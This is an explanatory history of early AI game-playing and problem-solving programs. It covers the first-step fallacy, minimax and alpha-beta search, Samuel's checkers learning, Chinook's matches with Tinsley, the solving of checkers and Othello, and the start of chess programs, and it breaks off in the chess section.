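# Early AI problems whose first successes did extend to full mastery

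## What does it mean for an early AI success to lead to mastery?

Research on artificial intelligence began in the 1950s and early 1960s with programs for a short list of well-defined tasks. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers, and groups at Los Alamos, IBM and elsewhere wrote chess programs. Other programs proved theorems of elementary logic, worked calculus exercises or recognised typed characters. Each did a little of what only people had done before, and most did it badly. Machines eventually matched or surpassed human experts on all these tasks, and later on the board game Go, and in a few cases nothing remained to improve. Reaching expert level took about a decade in symbolic integration and about half a century in Go.

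Some well-informed critics had warned against expecting any such thing.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and mathematician, organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952, but by the end of the decade the field had disappointed him. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that early progress had given many researchers the illusion that a working system was just around the corner. They had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. The number of solved problems is therefore a misleading measure of progress, because people solve the easy ones first.

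Bar-Hillel later generalized this into a warning he called the fallacy of the first step. As Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) retells it, getting a machine to do poorly a task it could not do at all before is usually a far smaller step than getting it from there to doing the task correctly. At a symposium in October 1967, he gave the example of a chess program that plays its first six or seven moves well but may still be unable to play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of MIT had praised a chess program by his colleague Richard Greenblatt, and Bar-Hillel conceded that he seemed to have been wrong. Then he went to MIT and played the program himself. It made its opening moves by the book, each within a second or so. At the tenth move, Bar-Hillel made a move experts would not have recommended. The program computed for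 a minute and a half and blundered so badly that its defeat was clear. One game, retold in a magazine decades later, is weak evidence of the program's general strength, but it illustrates the fallacy because a program's book moves are little guide to how it will play once the book runs out.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He reported that each had followed much the same course, with early success on simple tasks (or poor work on complex ones) and then diminishing returns. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

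Bar-Hillel warned that even the right approach may have much further to go than its first success suggests. Dreyfus's tree-climber has the wrong approach altogether, so climbing higher will not help him. On both views, an early success does not support a forecast of full success, but neither view implies that full success will never come.

Dreyfus had separate arguments for that stronger conclusion. He held that people take in cues at the fringe of consciousness, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity, and that a digital computer can do none of these. He sorted tasks by how much they depend on these abilities. He put checkers, reading typed pages, and theorem proving in decidable parts of mathematics (those where a mechanical procedure can settle every question) in a "simple formal" class, where he expected progress. He put chess, Go, undecidable mathematics, and recognizing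 complex patterns in noise in a "complex formal" class, where he expected little. He thought everyday language was wholly intractable. The later mastery of checkers fits his forecast, but the mastery of chess and Go contradicts it.

Nobody had explained why some first steps do lead to full success. The fallacy is to expect that *the same path* leads there, and a problem can be mastered by a method that owes little to the first program. For each problem, it therefore matters whether the early method developed into the final one or was replaced.

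### Three grades of mastery

"Mastery" can mean several things, and arguments about AI often slide between them. Dreyfus himself suggested a test. He would not count special-purpose programs, such as those for integration, as clear successes until someone had tried them against human professionals and, where possible, against programs that used no heuristics. (A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but carries no guarantee.)

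A program is at *expert level* when it does the task about as well as skilled professionals. It is *superhuman* when it does better than the best of them. Mastery is *complete* when the program gives the right answer in every case the problem covers, so that a later program could be faster but not better. Because completeness is measured against the problem rather than against people, a superhuman chess program may still fall short of it by making mistakes that no human opponent can punish.

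Completeness doesn't have to come last, either. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. Soon afterwards, as Dreyfus pointed out, a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Wang's program could do this because the theorems belonged to propositional logic, which has a decision procedure, an algorithm that always halts with a correct yes or no. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no decision procedure can exist for mathematics as a whole, so machines can become expert or superhuman there but never complete.

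None of the three grades implies breadth. Thielscher (2008) remarked in *General Game Playing* that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play a decent game of tic-tac-toe.

### What it means to solve a game

Researchers have more exact terms for mastery of two-player games without chance or hidden information. Every such game that must end has a *game-theoretic value*, which is the result when neither side makes a mistake. In *Semi-Strongly Solved*, Takizawa (2024) sets out the three usual levels of solving a game, which differ in how much one must know beyond this value.

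A game is *ultra-weakly solved* when someone has established its value, even without finding a way to achieve it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect a pair of opposite sides of the board. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere, pretend to be second, and follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the winning strategy must belong to the first player. This proof doesn't show the first player how to win, so it would be odd to call an ultra-weak solution mastery.

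A game is *weakly solved* when we know its value from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves that value with a feasible amount of computation. Checkers reached this level in 2007. *Othello is Solved* (2023) announced the same result for Othello on the standard eight-by-eight board. A player who follows a weak solution never gets less than the game's value, but if the opponent blunders, the solution need not include the moves that turn the blunder into a win.

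A *strongly solved* game, such as Connect Four, has no such gap, because the solution covers every position that legal moves can reach. The extra coverage takes a lot of computing resources. Takizawa tried to list every reachable position of Othello on a six-by-six board and ran out of storage after more than four trillion. He still solved the small game in an intermediate sense, which he calls semi-strong. His solution covers all positions that can arise as long as at least one player makes no mistakes, which is enough for a perfect program facing a fallible human.

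Chess and Go remain unsolved. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) notes that even the number of valid positions in such games can be hard to establish. The paper adds a reduced version of the tile puzzle 2048 to the list of strongly solved games.

### How a program looks ahead

Most of the game programs in this history choose their moves by exploring a *game tree*: all the positions reachable from the present one, arranged by the moves that lead to them. One move by one player is a *ply*. The basic rule for finding the best move is *minimax*. I choose the move that is best for me on the assumption that you will then choose the reply that is worst for me, and so on down to the end. Takizawa writes it as a recursion. If $V(p)$ is the value of position $p$ for the side to move, and $p \cdot m$ is the position after move $m$, then

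$$V(p) = \max_{m} \, -V(p \cdot m),$$

and at the end of the game $V(p)$ is simply the result. The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

A tree two plies deep is enough to show how it works. Suppose the first player has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers show how good each final position is for the first player.

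| Move | Values after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, 6 | 4 |
| B | 2, 8, 5 | 2 |
| C | 3, 9, 1 | 1 |

The opponent will answer each move with the lowest number in its row, so the moves are worth 4, 2 and 1, and the first player picks A. The 9 in the last row doesn't matter because the opponent would never choose it.

Plain minimax examines all nine final positions. *Alpha-beta search* reaches the same choice after examining only five. The first row shows that A guarantees 4. The first reply to B gives 2, so B is worth at most 2, which is less than A, and the program drops B without examining the 8 and the 5. The first reply to C gives 3, which is also below 4, so the program drops C too. The name comes from the two bounds that the program carries through a deeper tree. Alpha is the value that the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the most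 that the opponent will have to concede.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it takes the rows in the order C, B, A, each move is better than the one before, so the program can't skip anything and examines all nine positions. Good programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which move to try first.

With $b$ moves in every position, a search of $d$ plies has $b^d$ final positions. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering needs to examine only about $b^{d/2}$ of them, so it can search twice as deep for roughly the same work. In the small tree, to show that A is worth at least 4, the program must check every reply to A, but no other move of its own. To show that B and C are no better, it must check both moves, but only one good reply to each. Each half of the argument covers all the moves of one side and a single move of the other, so it branches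 only at every second ply. For an even depth, the exact minimum is $2b^{d/2} - 1$ final positions, which is five for $b = 3$ and $d = 2$.

That is a huge gain, but it is not nearly enough to reach the end of most games. *Othello is Solved* estimates that Othello has about ten moves per position and 58 moves per game, or some $10^{58}$ possible games. Halving the exponent still leaves $10^{29}$ of them.

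So a program that has to move in a few minutes stops searching after some number of plies and estimates the value of each position it has reached, using a formula or network called an *evaluation function*. A crude one for checkers would count each side's pieces and give kings extra weight. Samuel's program, in Dreyfus's description, searched to a depth that varied with the position and then scored the positions it reached on several such parameters. The numbers in the small tree could also be scores of this kind. Minimax then finds the best move according to the estimates, so the quality of the move depends on their accuracy. To solve a game, a program has to replace the estimates with actual results.

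Dreyfus thought a chess program's evaluations would either stay crude or never finish. Whether a piece is in danger, for example, depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose the attacker's king, which side is ahead, and much else. As a programmer refines the definition of danger, it has to take in more of the board, until the program's definitions begin to depend on one another in a circle. Dreyfus seems to have underrated deep search, which can make up for much of the crudeness in an evaluation function. If the program plays out the captures before it counts the pieces, it needs no definition of danger, because a piece that was in danger is already gone from the count.

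### Measuring strength

To call a game program expert or superhuman, one needs a scale that holds people and machines together. Chess and Go use the *Elo rating*, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, then A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent the exponent is −0.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games that is 76 points, whether from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws. Only the difference between ratings matters. A rating measures a player against a field of opponents, so a high enough one can establish that a program is superhuman, but no rating can establish that it is perfect.

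### The choice of cases

The case histories cover six problems. On five of them, programs had well-known first successes in the 1950s or early 1960s, and machines have since reached at least expert level on a substantial part of the problem. The sixth, Go, had a much weaker start, but it is included because Dreyfus grouped it with chess among the games he thought calculation alone would not master.

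Choosing problems by their outcomes limits what they can prove. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, listed three advances that had set off unjustified speculation. The first was Samuel's checkers program, whose single win over a strong player led some people to believe that checkers was solved. The second was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, whose name encouraged hopes of a truly general problem solver, and the third was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s. Someone choosing promising first steps in 1960 would have picked the General Problem Solver as readily as the checkers program, but the methods of the General Problem Solver never led to a truly general one. The six cases can therefore show how a first success leads to mastery, but not how often this happens, and any features they share may be just as common among problems that stalled.

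The table gives the date when machines first reached each grade. If parts of a problem were solved at different times, it lists those parts separately.

| Problem | First success | Date of mastery | Grade of mastery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | By 1955 Samuel's program plays a fair game; in the early 1960s it beats a former Connecticut champion | Mid-1990s; 2007 | Superhuman; then complete (weakly solved) |
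| Chess | 1956: the Los Alamos program beats a beginner on a six-by-six board | 1997, beyond dispute by the mid-2000s | Superhuman; unsolved |
| Go | Late 1960s: first programs play whole games at beginner level | 2016–2017 | Superhuman; unsolved |
| Symbolic integration | 1961: James Slagle's program SAINT solves first-year calculus problems | About 1970 | Complete in theory for elementary functions; software still covers only part of the method |
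| Reading print and handwriting | 1950s: machines read typed characters in fixed styles | 1990s for clean print; later for handwriting | Expert level; incomplete on damaged pages and difficult hands |
| Theorem proving | 1957: the Logic Theorist proves 38 of 52 theorems | By 1960 for propositional logic; 2020s for research mathematics | Complete for propositional logic; expert level for research mathematics |

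## How did checkers go from a learning program to a solved game?

Arthur Samuel, an electrical engineer known for his work on vacuum tubes, joined IBM in 1949, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and one that learned by 1955. He chose checkers over chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning methods, and he refused to give the program standard openings or other human advice on how to play. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it, though he later said he was not a very good player.

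In checkers, each side starts with twelve pieces on the 32 dark squares of an eight-by-eight board. An ordinary piece, or man, moves one square diagonally forward. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. Pieces capture by jumping, and a player who can capture must do so. A player who cannot move loses.

Before any learning, Samuel's program usually looked at least three plies ahead, and went further where a capture was pending, up to twenty. It scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. The most important feature was the balance of pieces, with a king worth one and a half men. A move took about 30 seconds.

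### Learning by storing positions

Samuel called his first method rote learning. Each time the program searched, it scored the current position by working back from positions three plies ahead, then saved the position and score on magnetic tape. If a search in a later game reached the same position at its three-ply limit, the program used the saved score instead of calculating a new one. Because that score already reflected three plies of search, the new result reflected six. The program saved that result too, and another game could extend it to nine.

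The method needed some changes before it worked. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so after enough games the program scored all its moves equally and had no basis for choosing ones that would finish the game. Samuel had the program reduce a score slightly each time it moved the score back one ply up the tree, so that it chose faster wins and slower losses. To save tape, he also had it erase stored positions that grew too old. A position's age rose at intervals and halved whenever the program used it.

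After playing many games against itself and people, and following many more from books, the program had stored about 53,000 positions on tape. It played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings many moves ahead, but it had hardly improved in the middle game. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to improve significantly there. He rated the program a better-than-average novice but "definitely not" an expert.

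### Learning by adjusting weights

His second method, generalization, stored no positions at all. The program improved its evaluation function instead, which had the form

$$S(p) = a(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i f_i(p).$$

Here $a(p)$ is the piece advantage in position $p$, the $f_i$ are sixteen other features, such as mobility or control of the centre, and the $w_i$ are their weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program had to choose sixteen of them and find the size and sign of each weight.

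To do that, it needed some way to tell that a weight was wrong, and the only measure of a position it had was the evaluation function itself. Samuel's solution was to use the fact that looking ahead makes a crude evaluation more reliable. At each turn the program recalled the score it had given the position at its previous turn without looking ahead, and compared it with the score it now obtained by search:

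$$\delta = S_{\text{search now}} - S_{\text{direct, one turn earlier}}.$$

If $\delta$ was positive, the earlier position had probably been better than its score, so the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it less. If $\delta$ was negative, the reverse held. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of $\delta$, and it set the weights from these correlations rather than changing them by $\delta$ directly. The feature with the weakest correlation after a move received a mark. A feature with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top of the list replaced it.

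Samuel noticed a loophole in this scheme. A program whose only goal is to make its earlier scores agree with its later ones can succeed by measuring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He closed the loophole by setting the piece-advantage term himself and not letting the program change it.

The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

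In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its weights swung wildly, and at least twenty different features ranked first at some point. One cause was that Alpha treated an opponent's blunders as evidence that its own evaluations were good, so Samuel made it learn more cautiously from unexpectedly good results. He also made it replace features more slowly. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel warned that the two results were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha during some of the games. He now described the program as a better-than-average player. It was good in the middle game, where rote learning had been weak, but it played openings poorly, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a double corner.

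A weighted sum is also limited because it counts each feature separately, while the importance of a guarded back row, for example, may vary greatly with the kind of position. Samuel's 1967 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described a remedy that began with a suggestion from Arnold Griffith, an MIT graduate student. The program sorted related features into small groups and gave each feature only a few possible values, such as +1 if one side has the advantage, −1 if the other has it, and 0 if they are equal. Five such features have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of values. A "signature table" held a learned value for each combination, and further tables combined the results of the first ones.

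Samuel trained the tables on positions from master games and counted how often the program rated the master's move above the alternatives. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement, the tables scored 0.48 after about 174,000 moves, compared with 0.26 for the weighted sum. This means the tables rated the master's move above 74% of the alternatives and the weighted sum rated it above 63%, with hardly any look-ahead in either case. The evaluation function had clearly improved, but the program still couldn't beat masters.

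Samuel's learning program never led to a solved game. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he recalled expecting the tables to become vastly superior with longer training. Instead, even players below master strength found ways to lead the program into positions it played very badly. He did not see how to fix this at the time and had other pressing work, so he stopped. Looking back, he thought the program's improvement owed more to the machine's speed than to any merit in the learning procedure.

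### One win and its consequences

The public had a very different impression, mostly because of a single game. In 1962, for a book by Feigenbaum and Feldman, Samuel wanted a good example of the program's play, and he arranged for it to meet Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. The program won. (Some accounts give 1963, which was the year of the rematch.)

IBM's research newsletter called Nealey a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, disputes both claims. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and he had not played in any of the leading tournaments. He seems to have earned his reputation by beating local players.

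Schaeffer later analyzed the game with Chinook, his own checkers program. The position was a draw until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved his last man off the back row and let the program have a king without getting anything in return. An eleven-ply search by Chinook was enough to show that this lost by force. Nine moves later Samuel's program blundered too, with a move that Samuel had annotated as a master stroke. Nealey could have drawn, but he missed the chance. He then praised the machine for playing the ending "without one misstep".

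In the rematch, played by mail, Nealey won one game and drew five. The program did much worse against the best players. Samuel reported that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, beat it in all four games they played by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. According to the University of Alberta account, the program lost four games to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury, at the 1966 world championship match. In either version, these games are better evidence of the program's strength than its one win over Nealey.

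But people remembered the win, and over the years they came to believe that Samuel had solved checkers, which he never claimed. In 1979 a writer in the magazine *Omni* stated that computers had become unbeatable at the game several years earlier. Researchers moved on to chess and, apart from a program at Duke University in the 1970s, largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down his application for checkers research, and the official began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before.

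This is an unusual form of the first-step fallacy. People thought checkers had already been mastered, not just that the first success would lead to mastery, so hardly anyone did the remaining work.

### Chinook

Schaeffer, of the University of Alberta, had written a strong chess program, but in the late 1980s he saw that he couldn't match the resources IBM was about to spend on chess. Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers* quotes him as saying he "naively thought" he could solve checkers instead. He started Chinook in 1989, soon found a solution was out of reach, and set out to beat the world champion.

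Chinook, the program that finally reached the top in checkers, kept Samuel's look-ahead and his type of evaluation function but dropped the learning that he had cared about most. Search and evaluation were two of its four main parts. In 1992 its alpha-beta search looked at least 19 plies ahead on average and went deeper along interesting lines. Its evaluation function, like Samuel's, was a weighted sum, with about two dozen components, but the programmers set the weights by hand. They had tried to find the weights automatically with linear equations, neural networks and genetic algorithms, but hand tuning gave better results.

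The third part was a set of endgame tables, which listed the true result of every position with few pieces on the board. Samuel's rote learning also stored positions, but its scores were estimates, while these were exact. In 1992 the tables covered all positions with up to seven pieces and some with eight, about 40 billion positions. The fourth part was a library of openings, Chinook's weakest point in 1992. For the next match the team obtained a much larger collection from Martin Bryant, who had written a rival program. They spent months checking it by deep search and corrected several hundred positions. They also looked for good moves that players had abandoned or never tried, to surprise an opponent who had memorized the published literature.

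Hubert Dreyfus had argued that a programmer who tries to define danger in chess will have to consider more and more of the board. The Chinook team ran into this problem in checkers. About half of the worst errors in their evaluations came from one tactic, in which a player gives up a man and then captures two. A rule would have had to consider 28 of the 32 squares to recognise it reliably, and the team found such rules extremely hard to write without mistakes. So they had the computer search eight million simplified patterns in advance to find whether the tactic succeeded in each, and store each answer as a single bit in a one-megabyte table. With two simpler patterns added, the table removed roughly three quarters of the major errors.

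### The matches with Tinsley

The champion was Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and Baptist minister who may have dominated his game more completely than anyone has dominated any other. Schaeffer (1996), in *Marion Tinsley*, counts seven losses, two of them to Chinook, over thousands of games in the last 45 years of Tinsley's life.

Tinsley and Chinook played their first match in 1990, an informal one of fourteen games. In the tenth game, Schaeffer had just made Chinook's tenth move when Tinsley looked up and told him he would regret it. Chinook, searching twenty moves ahead, evaluated its position as better. Over the next several moves it evaluated the position as even, then as worse for itself, and Schaeffer resigned. Tinsley later wrote that he had seen the win by the following move. Schaeffer estimated that the program would have had to search sixty moves ahead to detect that its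 tenth move was a mistake. The other thirteen games were draws, so Tinsley won the match.

The same year, Chinook finished second to Tinsley in the United States championship, which entitled it to challenge for the world title. The American and English checkers federations refused to approve the match. Tinsley wanted to play because human opponents mostly played for a draw against him, but Chinook took risks. He resigned his title and signed up to play Chinook. The federations then created a separate world championship for man against machine.

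The match took place in London in August 1992. Tinsley won four games, Chinook won two, and they drew 33. The match was closer than the score suggests. With two games left, Tinsley led three to two, and one of his three wins was a forfeit caused by a computer fault, as Scientific American recounts. Schaeffer then set Chinook to play aggressively to try to catch up, and it lost again.

For the rematch, in Boston in August 1994, Chinook ran on faster hardware, searched about two plies deeper, and had tables of 148 billion positions. The first six games were draws. Tinsley then withdrew because of ill health and gave up the title to Chinook, which became the first program to hold a world championship in any game of skill. Doctors diagnosed him with cancer within days, and he died in April 1995.

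Chinook never beat Tinsley in a match, and nobody can say whether the 1994 program was the better player. The evidence that it was superhuman comes from its results against everyone else. It kept the title against Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer considered the second-best human player, with one win each and 18 draws. In January 1995 it beat him with one win, no losses and 31 draws. In 1994 and 1995 it played 152 games against masters and grandmasters and 44 against commercial programs, and lost only one game, because of a programming error. By early 1996 the American federation rated it at 2712 and the best human, Ron King, at 2632. An 80-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only about 60%, but draws are so common in top-level checkers that even a much stronger player can't win many games.

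### Solving the game from the end

A perfect player would settle the question about Tinsley, since it could never lose to anyone if checkers is a draw. In July 2007, Schaeffer's team announced that they had weakly solved checkers and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They combined a method that worked backward from the end of the game with one that worked forward from the start.

The backward method, *retrograde analysis*, produced the endgame tables. It starts with the 120 positions that have a single piece, all of which are won by the side with the piece. A man can stand on 28 squares (on the far row it would be a king), a king can stand on all 32, and the piece can have either colour, which gives (28 + 32) × 2. Next come the positions with two pieces. The program first marks those that the rules decide at once, and those where a capture leads to a one-piece position with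 a known result. It then goes through the rest repeatedly. A position is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. When a pass finds nothing new, neither side can force a win in the positions that remain, so they are draws. The program then does the same with three pieces, using the two-piece results, and so on.

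The program never has to estimate anything, but the number of positions grows very fast.

| Pieces on the board | Number of positions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 6,972 |
| 4 | 7.1 million |
| 6 | 2.5 billion |
| 8 | 406 billion |
| 10 | 34.8 trillion |
| All positions with 1 to 10 pieces | 39.3 trillion |
| All positions with 1 to 24 pieces | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The team finished the eight-piece tables in 1996 and then suspended the project for lack of computing power. They resumed in 2001, when faster machines rebuilt in a month what had taken seven years, and completed the ten-piece tables in 2005. They compressed the 39 trillion results into 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. Some of these endings are far beyond human play. In one ten-piece position, forcing a win takes 279 plies.

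### Solving the game from the start

The tables don't cover the opening position, which has 24 pieces, so the team had to search forward from it until every relevant line of play reached a position in the tables. Because captures are compulsory in checkers, the number of pieces soon falls, which makes this search easier.

They chose which lines to search with *proof-number search*, a method that Victor Allis and two colleagues had devised for solving games. For every unsettled position, the program tracks the minimum number of further positions it would have to settle to prove a given result. Suppose the goal is to prove that Black can at least draw, and Black has two possible moves. After the first move, White has three replies, all unsettled, so a proof would require at least three more results. After the second, White has two replies, and the tables already show that one of them leads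 to a draw, so only one more result is needed. Black needs only one good move, so the count for Black's position is the smaller number, one, and the program works on that remaining reply next. In general, the program takes the minimum when the side trying to secure the result is to move, and the sum when the opponent is to move, because the proof must answer every reply.

A central program kept the tree of positions and handed them out to an average of about 50 computers. For each position, Chinook first ran an ordinary alpha-beta search for about 15 seconds. If that didn't settle the position, a second program ran a version of proof-number search for up to 100 seconds. If neither search settled it, the central program used Chinook's estimate of the position to decide how urgently to pursue it. At first, the central program treated any position with a large enough advantage as won, which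 quickly produced an outline of a proof. It then filled in the gaps by raising the threshold step by step until it counted only real wins.

A proof has to cover only a small part of the game. Because good players draw so often, championship tournaments since 1934 have started each game with three plies chosen at random from an approved list, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007). The proof needed only 19 of the roughly 300 such openings.

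Black has seven possible first moves. For one of them, the team examined all seven of White's replies and found that none wins for White and one draws, so Black can at least draw. To show that Black can't win with any of the other six first moves, the team needed only one good reply by White to each. Five of these moves required checking one opening each. For the sixth, human experts thought the reply that needed the least checking was losing for White, so the team chose a different reply and had to check the seven ways Black could continue. In total, the team checked 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings.

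The stored tree has about ten million positions, each backed by a search of about ten million more, so the forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰, or five million times as many. Alpha-beta search alone would have had to examine around 10²¹ positions even on very favourable assumptions, and tables for the entire game would have taken about 10¹⁸ bytes after compression. Combining search with tables worked because the search could stop when it reached a position in the tables, which had to cover only positions with ten pieces or fewer.

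This is also why the solution is weak rather than strong. The team left out whatever it didn't need to prove the draw, which can include the moves that punish an opponent's mistake. Most of the tournament openings have no proven value either. When IEEE Spectrum asked Schaeffer about a strong solution, he said he had neither the patience nor the technology.

### Can anyone trust the result?

A computation that runs for years on dozens of machines will almost certainly meet faulty memory, bad data transfers or bugs. After the 1992 match, the team had already found wrong values in some of the endgame tables, and concluded that Chinook had been lucky not to lose the first game because of them. For the proof, they verified all the results, ran consistency checks, and had other people independently recompute some parts. They also developed an improved algorithm to prevent a subtler error. A game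 can be a draw because a position repeats, so the value of a position can depend on how the players reached it, and a program that ignores this will record some false draws.

They also argued that a stray error would probably not matter. A wrong value forty plies from the start can change the final result only if it changes the outcome at every level above it, and another move at one of those levels usually keeps the outcome the same. This argument works well for isolated errors but less well for a bug that affects many positions in the same way, where the independent checks matter more. Jaap van den Herik of Maastricht University, who had seen the details, told Scientific American that he was close to 100% sure of the proof. The result was expected, since grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers was a draw.

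### Othello was next

The team expected Othello to be the next popular game solved, though they thought it would take considerably more computing. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any lines of enemy discs that they enclose. Programs already played it better than any human. In 1997 Michael Buro's Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, as Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* records. The team was right, but the solution took sixteen years. Hiroki Takizawa of the Japanese company Preferred Networks announced in October 2023 that he had solved Othello, which, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play.

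His method was different because an Othello board fills up as the game goes on, leaving no small set of endings to store in a table. But every game ends after at most sixty discs are played, so a program can search to the end. Takizawa first listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares and at least one legal move, treating mirror images as the same. He had Edax, a strong existing Othello program, spend ten seconds estimating the result of each. From these he picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would mean the whole game was a draw. To prove those predictions, he had a modified Edax use alpha-beta search to exactly solve later positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever a result differed from the estimate, he recalculated which positions the proof still needed.

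*Othello is Solved* reports that solving the game took about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and a search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers. At the speed the paper gives for Edax, a single three-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years, but Takizawa used the company's supercomputer. The search was still far smaller than earlier researchers had predicted, which he credits to how he set it up.

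Takizawa spent much of the effort on positions where one side seemed to be clearly winning. He could not skip these, because even a lopsided estimate is not a proof, and Edax may be less accurate in positions that rarely occur in real games. As with checkers, he can't entirely rule out hardware errors, but nearly all the machines had error-correcting memory, and he published the programs and results so that others can repeat any part of the calculation. He says the result only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because his perfect player still has to solve some positions with 36 empty squares during the game, and a few of them take a great deal of computation.

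## How did chess programs overtake the world champion?

Nobody has solved chess, but since the mid-2000s even the best human players have been unable to match the programs. The programs reached this level largely by searching every move, an approach that the first person to analyse the problem in detail had judged slow and weak.

That person was Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he began by ruling out perfect play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions, and a 40-move game can go in some 10¹²⁰ ways. A list giving the best move in every position would need about 10⁴³ entries. Shannon therefore aimed for a skilful game rather than a perfect one, using an approximate evaluation function. His example was

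$$f = 200\,\Delta_{\text{king}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}} + 3\,\Delta_{\text{minor}} + \Delta_{\text{pawn}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{moves}}.$$

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. The minor pieces are bishops and knights, and the weak pawns are doubled, backward or isolated ones. The last term is the difference in the number of legal moves.

Shannon described two ways to use such a function. A *type A* program examines every move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then chooses by minimax. Looking three moves ahead for each side would require evaluating about a billion positions, which would take over 16 minutes at a million positions a second, a speed Shannon called very optimistic. The program would also misjudge any line that stopped in the middle of an exchange. If the search ends with White capturing a queen, the program counts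 White as a queen ahead, even when Black can recapture at once.

A *type B* program follows forcing lines until the position is quiet, and only then evaluates it. It examines only the moves that look promising, and becomes more selective as it looks further ahead. This is closer to how people play. In one experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered just 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon expected a type B program to play "a fairly strong game" at human speed, but warned that it must not discard moves that only look bad, such as leaving a piece open to capture when the opponent can't safely take it.

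He also pointed out a mistake in Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside because it sometimes lost. Poe was right about the person, but he assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that wins occasionally. This is an extreme form of the first-step fallacy, since it treats full mastery as no harder than the first success.

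### The first programs chose selection

The Los Alamos program of 1956 was type A, but it looked only two moves ahead for each side, on a six-by-six board without bishops. Programmers who wanted to play the full game chose to search only selected moves. Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM had a complete program running in 1957. It checked each position for things like whether the king was in check and whether either side could win material, then used the results to pick seven plausible moves. It did the same for each reply, to a depth of four plies, for a total of 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions. The Computer History Museum's *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) gives the same total and a computing time of eight minutes. Searching all 30 moves at every ply would have meant over 800,000 positions and taken more than a day and a half per move.

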